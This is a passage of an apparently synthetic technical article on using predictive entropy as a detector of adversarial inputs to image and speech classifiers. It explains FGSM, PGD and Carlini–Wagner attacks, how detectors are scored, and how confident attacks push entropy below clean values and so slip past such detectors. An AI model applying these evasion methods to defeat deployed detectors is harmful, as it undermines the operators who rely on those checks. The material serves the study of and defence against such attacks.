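# Predictive entropy as a warning of adversarial inputs, and why clean and attacked data overlap

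## Entropy, adversarial inputs and how a detector is scored

Predictive entropy measures how unsure a classifier is about a single input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes, and most modern ones do so by giving each class a probability. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly across the classes. Because entropy takes very little computation, researchers have proposed using it to warn that somebody has altered an input to fool the classifier, or that a deployed model's accuracy has begun to fall.

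A classifier should be uncertain about some clean inputs, such as a blurred photograph or a badly written digit, and it can give an adversarial input the wrong label with near certainty. The entropies of clean and adversarial inputs therefore overlap, and adversarial inputs sometimes have the lower entropy.

### From scores to entropy

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each of its K classes. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

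p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the logits of two classes is called the margin, and it determines the ratio of their probabilities. With four classes, a margin of about 4.57 over each of the other three gives the leading class a probability of 0.97.

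Predictive entropy condenses the whole list of probabilities into one number:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The minimum is 0, when one class has all the probability, and the maximum is log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For four classes:

| Class probabilities | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) |
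| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.5 | 1.24 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The two middle rows have the same highest probability but very different entropies, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. When the highest probability is close to 1, the entropy can vary only slightly. For example, with four classes and a highest probability of 0.97, it must lie between 0.13 and 0.17. With two classes, the highest probability and the entropy determine each other.

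Many experiments report the highest class probability instead of the entropy. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested both the highest probability and the divergence of the output from a uniform distribution. This divergence equals log K − H(p), so it ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of entropy. The two measures gave highly correlated results, so figures for the highest probability are a reasonable guide to entropy, though not a substitute for measuring it.

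A prediction can have low entropy and still be wrong. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest class probability averaged 91%. The exponential in softmax turns modest differences in logits into lopsided probabilities. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves every predicted label the same but lowers the entropy in the first row of the table from 0.17 to about 0.003. An entropy of 0.2 can therefore be ordinary for one network and unusual for another, so anyone using entropy as a warning has to set the threshold separately for each model.

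### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input, or attacked input, is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition: an altered input x′ is adversarial if it is within a small distance ε of a natural input x and the classifier mislabels it. The limit ε is there to keep the true class the same. Without it, an attacker could repaint a picture of a cat as a dog, and the classifier would be right to label it "dog".

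For images the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value:

max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

Experimenters often write ε as a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses up this allowance in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss L, that is, how fast the penalty for a wrong answer grows as each pixel changes, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

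x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes do so much harm. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights of average size m, the attack shifts it by εmn. Each pixel barely changes, but the shifts all push the same way, and even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point within the limit, takes a step of size α, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back inside the limit, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a multi-step form of FGSM:

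xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

where Π is the operation that pulls the image back within ε of the original. The extra steps matter a good deal. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, attacked a classifier that labelled 89% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a limit of 8/255, FGSM cut its accuracy to 14% and PGD to under 1%.

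Both methods need the gradient ∇ₓ L, so they are natural white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may still send the model inputs and observe its answers, or may build a similar model, attack that one, and try the same altered inputs on the target. These transferred attacks often work, but less well than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images to make it more robust, and its accuracy was 46% under their strongest white-box attack and above 64% under attacks transferred from other networks.

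"White-box" here describes access to the classifier. An attacker can know every weight without knowing that a detector is in use, as Aldahdooh and colleagues assumed in their tests. An adaptive attack is designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Good results against ordinary PGD are no evidence that a detector will perform well against an adaptive attack.

### How a detector is judged

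A detector based on entropy flags an input if its entropy exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe how well it works. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Here, a clean input is one that nobody has tampered with, even if it is noisy or ambiguous.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose three clean images have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two attacked images have entropies of 0.4 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.65 catches one of the two attacked images with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.35 catches both but also flags one of the three clean images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold.

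The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked image has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

An AUROC of 0.1 is a different kind of failure from 0.5, because the score separates the two groups well but in the wrong order. In nine out of ten pairs of one clean and one attacked input, the attacked input has the lower entropy, so a detector that flags high entropy will mostly flag clean inputs. Flagging low entropy instead would give an AUROC of 0.9, but the defender has to choose the direction before seeing the attacks. A researcher who reverses the rule after seeing 0.1 has used knowledge that nobody running a live system would have, unless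 there is good reason to expect every attack to move entropy the same way.

Classifiers tend to be less certain when they make mistakes on unaltered inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest class probability to separate correct predictions from wrong ones and got AUROCs of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The wrong predictions still had high average probabilities of 86%, 80% and 66%, but these were lower than for the correct ones. Results like these are a large part of why uncertainty looked promising as a warning of attacks.

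In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran PGD against 14 CIFAR-10 networks and found the order reversed, with attacked images tending to get more confident predictions than clean ones. When they used low confidence as a sign of attack, the AUROC was 0.370 at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. The networks became more confident in their wrong answers as the attack got stronger. Kalita and Singh measured the highest class probability rather than entropy, but the two measures almost always agree when confidence is this high.

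AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) criticize plain accuracy for a similar reason. A detector that is right 60% of the time could be very useful if it never flags a clean image, but worthless if it flags many. They ask for both the true positive and false positive rates, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

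### Which inputs count

Two studies can test the same detector against the same attack and report different numbers because they include different inputs. Conventions differ on whether to include failed attacks, which leave the label unchanged, and clean inputs that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the classifier to have labelled the original input correctly, while others count any change of label as a successful attack.

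Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, report results with and without the attacks that failed to change the classifier's label. Their classifier told cats from dogs, and they averaged its predictions over 20 passes with parts of the network randomly switched off. They compared the entropy of the average with mutual information, which measures how far the passes disagree. At the larger of their two perturbation limits, FGSM changed the label of only 55% of the images. With every attacked image counted, entropy had an AUROC of 0.480 and mutual information 0.529. Removing the failed attacks reversed their order, with entropy at 0.514 and mutual information at 0.491. All four scores are close to chance, so they are little evidence that either signal is better, but the reversal shows how easily the choice of test images can decide a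 close comparison.

The choice mattered much less for an attack that usually worked. A multi-step attack at the same limit changed 92% of the labels, and the AUROC of entropy was about 0.07 either way.

There is also no standard correction to apply. When Smith and Gal ran the same network in a single pass with dropout turned off, dropping the failed attacks lowered the AUROC of entropy from 0.302 to 0.285 for the multi-step attack and raised it from 0.502 to 0.550 for FGSM.

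Misclassified clean inputs have a more predictable effect, because a classifier tends to be less sure when it is wrong. Its natural mistakes add high entropies to the clean group, and a detector that flags high entropy will raise false alarms on them. Leaving these inputs out of the test makes the detector look better than it would be in use. Misclassified clean inputs can also cause false alarms in detectors that use other scores. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a detector that simplifies an image, for instance by reducing its range of colours, and checks how much the prediction changes. Its AUROC was 0.995 on handwritten digits and 0.871 on CIFAR-10, where it flagged 20% of clean images at the chosen threshold. The researchers attributed the weaker CIFAR-10 result to the classifier, which got only 78.3% of a sample of clean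 images right and gave unstable predictions for many of them. That is plausible, but photographs also differ from digits in other ways.

A very high score may therefore partly reflect how the test images were chosen. In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), a detector based on the statistics of natural images reached an AUROC of about 0.997 on a test that included only successfully attacked images and their clean originals. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the detector catches attacks that do damage, but it leaves out the failed attacks that a real system would also receive.

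Another approach is to score the classifier and the detector together. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) counts an attacked input as an error only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector lets it through, so failed attacks stay in the test set without counting as errors. A clean input counts as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector accepts it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) goes further and adds the classifier's mistakes on clean inputs to the detector's false positives and false negatives, so pairing a detector with a poor classifier doesn't improve its score.

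### Two jobs, three signals

Researchers still propose entropy, often in modified form, for flagging individual tampered inputs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slide a dark square across an image, compute the entropy of the prediction at each position, and treat a high average as a sign of attack. On CIFAR-10 their detector was more than 62% accurate in most cases and 96.5% at best. This average differs from the predictive entropy of the original image, and its success does not carry over to that simpler measure.

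The other job is to notice that a deployed model is failing. The operator has no correct labels for the incoming data and wants to know whether accuracy has dropped, perhaps because a camera lens is dirty or the weather has changed. A shift in the average may be enough to show this, even if no individual input stands out. The same signal can do well at this and badly at catching attacks. Kalita and Singh used the highest class probability as an alarm for image corruptions such as noise and blur, setting the threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. The alarm had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of its accuracy on shifted and on unshifted data. In the same study, that probability was almost always higher for PGD images than for clean ones, the reverse of what a detector needs.

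Researchers disagree about what a detector should measure. On the entropy view, tampering leaves an input in an uncertain region between classes, so the probabilities the classifier already produces are enough to reveal it. On the disagreement view, entropy doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, and conflicting answers from several models, or from several random versions of one model, are a better sign of tampering. On the distance view, the attacker has manipulated the output probabilities, so a detector should instead measure how far the input's features inside the network lie from those of the classes it learned. One such measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much those features normally vary.

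## The case that attacks make a classifier less certain

The case for entropy is that attacks usually stop just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's label flips. An attacker who wants an image to look unchanged has a small budget ε and may use most of it to reach the boundary. The old and new labels are equally probable on the boundary, so just past it the new label leads only narrowly and the wrong answer has high entropy. Most clean inputs lie well inside a class and have low entropy.

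### The decision-boundary argument

When only two classes have any real probability, the entropy depends on a single number. If the wrong class leads the right one by a margin m, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

| Margin past the boundary | Probability of the wrong class | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |

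The entropy warning is strong at a margin of 1 and almost gone at 5. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) explains that the boundary between two classes is flat in a network's last layer, so the margin between the classes grows in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary. The paper proves that a model's confidence is low only near a boundary and high everywhere else. This supports the entropy argument for attacks that barely cross a boundary but rules it out for attacks that go far past it.

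*Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) tracked entropy on one image as ε increased, using the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Entropy came close to its maximum at the ε where the model began to mislabel the image, then fell as ε grew further.

Attacks on text provide better evidence, because many of them stop as soon as the label changes. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared such attacks with versions that kept searching until the wrong label had a high probability, at least 0.9 on most datasets. In one test, a language model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Because there were only two classes, the paper's confidence detector was also an entropy detector. Its AUROC was 0.880 against a standard word-substitution attack and 0.819 against the version that kept searching.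 At a false positive rate of 10%, the share of attacks it caught fell from 64% to 31%.

So a good part of the detector's success came from the attacker stopping early. Continuing the attack barely affected how well the altered reviews kept their meaning, which human raters scored at 3.96 out of 5 for the ordinary attacks and 3.90 for the more confident ones. Limiting an attacker to small changes therefore doesn't guarantee that the wrong class wins by only a small margin, and *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports low entropy for most attacked images.

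### A signal that costs almost nothing

Predictive entropy is also easy to compute, because any classifier that outputs probabilities already supplies everything the formula needs. The defender can set the threshold from clean data alone, without guessing which attack will come. For instance, a threshold that 95% of clean inputs stay below gives a false positive rate of about 5%, as long as later clean inputs are similar.

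Maag and Fischer (2023) argued in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* that attacks raise uncertainty in networks that label every pixel of a scene. They computed the entropy at each pixel and averaged it over the image, without changing the network or running it twice. A threshold on this average often detected attacks better than two outlier detectors that were trained on clean images and used more features.

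Their strongest detector was less simple because it combined entropy with other output statistics and was trained on clean images and images altered by one weak attack. They then tested it on other attacks. One of these erased pedestrians from the labelling of street scenes and left the rest alone. Only about 15% of pixels were mislabelled, compared with 7% without an attack, yet the detector was 96.9% accurate. That figure uses the threshold that worked best in the test, so a defender who had to choose one beforehand would probably do worse. The detectors had more trouble with multi-step attacks that didn't aim for a particular label, which often left large regions with one confident wrong label.

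Averaging also discards information about where the uncertainty is. One of the detectors in a follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), is a small neural network that takes the whole map of pixel entropies as input.

### What Hendrycks and Gimpel measured

The idea goes back at least to *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), in which Hendrycks and Gimpel compared softmax outputs to detect attacks, as they had done earlier for misclassified inputs. They pointed out that an attack that stops when the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50% is often easy to spot, because clean images usually get a higher top probability.

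They tested how much harder an attack becomes when it must also hide this. They took CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly and measured how far each output was from uniform, which is log K − H(p). They then ran a multi-step attack that had to change the label while keeping this value within one, a half or a quarter of a standard deviation of the clean average.

| Allowed distance from the clean average | Size of the change (Euclidean) | Largest change to a pixel value (0–1 scale) | Attacks that succeeded |
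| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker who imitates clean outputs has to damage the image more. The change was 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, though attacks under the middle limit needed a smaller change than those under the loosest, and 70% of attacks still succeeded under the tightest. The experiment measures how much more an attacker must change an image to evade detection, but it gives no detection rate for ordinary attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers could already bypass the softmax detector.

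### Speech recognition

Some of the best results for plain entropy came from speech. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, attacked a system that recognised spoken digit sequences. At each moment of a recording, a small neural network gave probabilities for 95 possible speech states, and a second component turned these into digits. The attacker knew the network's weights and used PGD to make the system transcribe a different, randomly chosen sequence.

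The researchers calculated the entropy at every time step and kept the highest value from each recording. They fitted a Gaussian (bell curve) to these values for 1,000 benign recordings set aside for this purpose, and flagged any new recording whose value was improbable under the curve. The method needs no attacked examples. It also flags unusually low values, but attacked recordings tended to have higher entropy.

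The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 benign and 1,000 attacked recordings, using an ordinary network and three kinds that averaged several predictions. The deep ensemble averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout averaged 100 passes through one network, with random parts switched off each time, and the Bayesian network averaged predictions from five sets of weights drawn from a learned distribution. For these three, the researchers could also calculate mutual information.

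| Network | Entropy, ε = 0.05 | Entropy, ε = 0.02 | Mutual information, ε = 0.05 | Mutual information, ε = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.989 | 0.997 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.964 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.498 | 0.411 |
| Bayesian network | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.462 |

All the scores are AUROCs. Entropy worked about as well on the ordinary network as on the ones that needed more computation, and mutual information beat entropy only once, by 0.003.

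Däubener and colleagues had thought that smaller perturbations might be harder to detect, but entropy worked slightly better as a detector at ε = 0.02 on all four networks. The decision-boundary argument may explain this. The attacks produced more of the intended digits as ε rose to about 0.04, so at 0.02 more recordings were probably still between the original sequence and the attacker's. The task format may also have helped, because the attacker has to control a long run of predictions and a single uncertain one is enough to raise the maximum entropy.

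A digit recogniser is a small system, and every attack in the study was meant to produce a particular transcription. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) tested the idea on seven larger recognisers covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin. Their main detector took the median of the output probabilities at each time step and averaged it over the recording. They found average entropy about as good at catching targeted attacks. The main detector's mean AUROC was 0.989 against a targeted attack, 0.866 against PGD attacks meant only to spoil the transcription, and 0.597 against a genetic attack, which searches by trial and error without gradients. The genetic attack changed less than half of the words on every system, so there was less to detect.

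The 2020 result therefore held for large vocabularies when the attacker wanted a specific sentence, but it held less well for attackers who would accept any error.

### Training the losing classes to be equal

Two groups tried to strengthen the signal by changing how they trained the network. Pang, Du, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, looked at the classes that lose. Even if an attack gives the wrong label a probability of 0.97, the way the other 0.03 is spread may be unusual. Their measure, non-ME, is the entropy of the non-maximal classes after rescaling them to add up to one:

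non-ME(x) = −Σ_{k≠ŷ} q_k log q_k, where q_k = p_k / (1 − p_ŷ)

Here ŷ is the predicted class. The maximum, log(K − 1), occurs when all the losing classes are equally likely. Ordinary entropy contains the same quantity, but with a weight:

H(p) = h(p_ŷ) + (1 − p_ŷ) · non-ME(x)

where h is the entropy of a two-way split between the winner and all the other classes together. At a top probability of 0.97 the weight is only 0.03, so even a large change among the losing classes barely moves H. For example, with four classes:

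| Class probabilities | H(p) | non-ME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The second row shows what a confident attack might produce, with the true class still at a much higher probability than the other classes that weren't predicted. A detector using non-ME flags low values, whereas the usual entropy rule flags high ones.

This only works if clean images have evenly matched losing classes, and normally they don't. A picture of a cat tends to get a higher probability for "dog" than for "truck". Pang and colleagues therefore trained with a reverse cross-entropy loss:

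L_RCE(x, y) = −(1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_{k≠y} log p_k

Minimising this loss produces a network that gives the correct class y the lowest probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Reversing the sign of every logit then gives the correct class the highest probability and keeps the others nearly equal. The change didn't hurt accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 7.02%, against 7.13% with ordinary training.

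When an image's losing classes have equal probabilities, the shortest attack raises one of them until it wins, which makes the losing classes unequal. An attacker could keep them equal by raising them all together, but would then reach the decision boundary only where all K classes have probability 1/K, which is where ordinary entropy is highest. To avoid both unequal losing classes and high entropy, the attacker has to move the input further.

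Pang and colleagues tested the measure against several attacks, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that puts the wrong logit ahead by a chosen margin. The standard version needs no margin beyond crossing the boundary, and the high-confidence version used a margin of 10. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, reverse training | non-ME, ordinary training | non-ME, reverse training |
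| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.715 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.914 |
| BIM | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.947 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.288 | 0.536 |

The two Carlini–Wagner rows are a very good test of the decision-boundary argument, since both attacks target the same ordinary network. Low confidence identified the attack almost perfectly when it stopped at the decision boundary. When the attack continued past the boundary, the ranking was completely reversed, and attacked inputs received higher confidence than clean ones.

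Reverse training made non-ME much more useful, but on CIFAR-10 it was still close to guessing against the high-confidence attack. On handwritten digits it reached 0.934 against the same attack, up from 0.400 with ordinary training. So a confident attack can be detectable from the classes the classifier did not choose, though the evidence for photographs is weak. The defender also has to retrain the classifier, whereas one of entropy's main advantages is that it requires no retraining.

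### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to be uncertain about attacked images directly. A Prior Network outputs a positive number α_k for each class. Together these define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The prediction itself is the average list:

p_k = α_k / α_0, where α_0 = Σ_j α_j

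The total α_0 shows how firmly the network supports that prediction. With two classes, the values (100, 100) and (1, 1) both give a 50:50 prediction, but the first pair describes a clearly ambiguous image and the second an image about which the network has almost no information. Entropy is the same in both cases, so Malinin and Gales used mutual information as the Prior Network's score.

They trained one such network to give concentrated distributions for CIFAR-10 images and flat ones for FGSM images and images from other classes. They judged it by a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both changed the predicted label and got past the detector. They set the detection threshold where this rate equalled the share of clean images flagged by mistake.

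On an ordinary network, entropy detected FGSM, but BIM and a related multi-step attack had joint success rates above 90% even at small ε. Their joint success rates peaked at 15% against the specially trained Prior Network, although the only attack used in its training was FGSM. The two setups differ in both training and detection score, so the comparison doesn't show that entropy alone would have improved as much.

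In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales used a new loss to train a network to keep the correct label on attacked images while lowering α_0, the sum of its Dirichlet concentration parameters. With their example settings and ten classes, the target parameters for a clean image are 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. For an attacked image, they are 2 and 1. These targets correspond to predictive entropies of 0.46 and 2.27 nats, against a maximum of 2.30, so a network that learned them perfectly would also separate the two groups by ordinary entropy. Even after 1,000 steps of an attack designed to evade detection, the joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the other models. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

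A later test was less favourable. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) describes attacks on the uncertainty estimates of Prior Networks and similar models. One test measured how well a Prior Network separated familiar handwritten digits from unfamiliar Japanese characters. The area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.996 without an attack to 0.312 under the strongest attack on the digits, close to the lowest score possible in that test. The test measured detection of unfamiliar data rather than attacks, but it shows that an attacker can manipulate the uncertainty estimate.

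*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) also finds that entropy under attack depends on training. A classifier trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, had higher average entropy under attack than conventionally trained ones, including one trained on attacked images. The paper attributes this to small and unstable gradients, which slow the rise of the wrong logit. In its illustration, the class probabilities after an attack are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 for a conventional network and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the reinforcement-trained one. High average entropy under attack helps a detector only if the same network has low entropy on clean images.

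### Entropy of internal activations

In *Entropy-Based Non-Invasive Reliability Monitoring of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nazeri and Hafez (2025) found that attacks on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, shifted the entropy of activations in its early layers by 7%. Their detector was 90% accurate, with false positive and false negative rates below 20%. Like predictive entropy, it needs no change to the model.

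Activation entropy, however, differs from predictive entropy, which describes how probability is spread over the classes. An early layer has no classes yet and responds to features such as edges and textures, so its entropy describes how varied or widely spread those responses are. An attack could disturb these responses and still produce a confident label, or it could push an image up to a decision boundary while barely changing them.

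Papers also define entropy differently. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) applies softmax to a layer's activations, treating each neuron as a class. *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) turns the network's responses into a greyscale image, computes the entropy of the brightness values in each small patch and averages the results. The two methods can give different values for the same input, and neither value has to match the entropy of the final prediction.

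Nazeri and Hafez's results therefore support monitoring a network's internal responses, but provide little evidence about whether attacks make its predictions less certain. Nazeri and Hafez also describe the clean and attacked distributions as completely separate, which is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy, since a well-placed threshold between two separate distributions would produce no errors.

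## Which way an attack moves entropy

In some published experiments, attacked images have higher entropy than clean ones. In others they have lower entropy, and in a few both happen in the same classifier. With two classes, the direction depends only on how far the attack moves the margin relative to its starting value, and a single curve of entropy against margin covers every case.

### One attack, step by step

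Let the margin m be the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's logit, so that m is positive while the label is right and negative once an attack has succeeded. The correct class then has probability σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), the wrong class has σ(−m), and the entropy is

H(m) = −σ(m) log σ(m) − σ(−m) log σ(−m)

Replacing m with −m swaps the two terms and leaves the total unchanged, so entropy depends only on |m|. The slope takes two steps. Entropy changes with the correct class's probability p at the rate log((1 − p) / p), which is just −m, and p changes with m at the rate σ(m)·σ(−m). Multiplying the two rates gives

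dH/dm = −m · σ(m) · σ(−m)

Both logistic factors are always positive, so the sign of the slope depends on m alone. An attacker who steadily lowers m from a positive value therefore raises the entropy until m reaches zero, then reduces it. The entropy curve is flat at the boundary, steepest at margins of about 1.5 on either side, and nearly flat again at large margins.

Suppose a clean image starts at a margin of 4 and an attacker pushes the margin steadily down:

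| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Predicted label | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.982 | correct | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.881 | correct | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.500 | tied | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | wrong | 0.66 |
| −4 | 0.018 | wrong | 0.09 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | wrong | 0.0005 |

If the attacker stops at −0.5, the altered image has more than seven times the entropy of the original. At −4 the two entropies are identical, so no threshold can separate them. At −10 the attacked image has less than 1% of the original's entropy, so an alarm for high entropy would be more likely to flag the clean image. The uncertain images in the middle of the table reach the detector only if the attacker submits one of them.

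The pattern in the table depends on the clean margin, m₀, and the amount D by which the attack lowers it. The label changes once D exceeds m₀, and the entropy falls below its clean value once D exceeds 2m₀. Between those two points, the attack succeeds and the entropy is higher than its clean value, as expected from the decision-boundary argument. An attack that lowers the margin but does not change the label always raises entropy.

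The same attack can therefore raise the entropy of one image and lower that of another. With a shift of D = 8, an image that starts at a margin of 6 ends at −2, and its entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.37. An ambiguous image that starts at 2 ends at −6, and its entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.02.

How far an attack lowers the margin m, the true class's logit minus the other class's, depends on what the attack optimises. With two classes, FGSM and PGD try to increase the loss log(1 + exp(−m)), which keeps growing as m falls. If PGD has steps left after the label changes, it will therefore keep lowering m. In the standard Carlini–Wagner attack, pushing m below zero does not improve the objective.

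The direction also depends on ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change. If each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, FGSM shifts the margin in proportion to ε. Entropy then stays above its clean value until ε reaches twice the smallest value that changes the label, and falls below it after that. Real networks are not linear, but Kalita and Singh's results for PGD fit this pattern, since the reversal they found grew with ε.

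### Must entropy fall because probabilities sum to one?

Smith and Gal gave a more general reason to expect low entropy, which would also fit the reversed AUROCs they measured. An untargeted attack tries to minimise the probability of the current label, and a targeted attack tries to maximise the probability of a chosen one. They argued that both goals lower entropy as a side effect, because the probabilities must sum to one.

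This is right for a targeted attack that gets close to its goal. If the target has probability q, the entropy is highest when the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally, so

H ≤ h(q) + (1 − q) · log(K − 1)

where h is again the entropy of a two-way split. With ten classes, the ceiling is 1.79 nats at q = 0.5, 0.54 at q = 0.9 and 0.08 at q = 0.99. But experimenters usually count a targeted attack as successful as soon as the target has the highest probability. With ten classes that can happen at a probability barely above 0.1, when the entropy is close to its maximum of 2.30. The argument applies to attacks that continue until q is near one, which not every successful attack does.

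The constraint on entropy is much weaker for untargeted attacks. If the correct class's probability is driven to zero, the total probability of one can be split among the other K − 1 classes in any proportions, so entropy can be anything from 0 to log(K − 1). With two classes the upper limit is log 1 = 0, so entropy must be zero. With ten classes the limit is 2.20, only slightly below the 2.30 possible before the attack, and with 100 classes the difference is about 0.01.

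A four-class example shows how much freedom is left. The first probability in each row belongs to the correct class:

| Image | Class probabilities | Loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Attacked, one wrong class ahead | 0.001, 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.02 |
| Attacked, wrong classes tied | 0.001, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 6.91 | 1.11 |

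Both attacks give the correct class the same probability, so they produce the same loss, −log of that probability, which is what FGSM and PGD maximise. But compared with the clean image, one attack lowers the entropy to about a seventh and the other raises it to more than six times its original value.

The gradient still tends to push an attack towards a confident wrong prediction. The loss rises with each wrong class's logit at a rate equal to that class's current probability, so the most probable wrong class gets the strongest push. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can turn a small lead for one wrong class into a large one, whereas FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and cannot build on any lead its single step creates. This tendency of the search is a reason to expect lower entropy from PGD than from FGSM, but normalisation does not guarantee it, so with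 more than two classes the direction of the entropy change has to be measured.

### Strong attacks and weak ones

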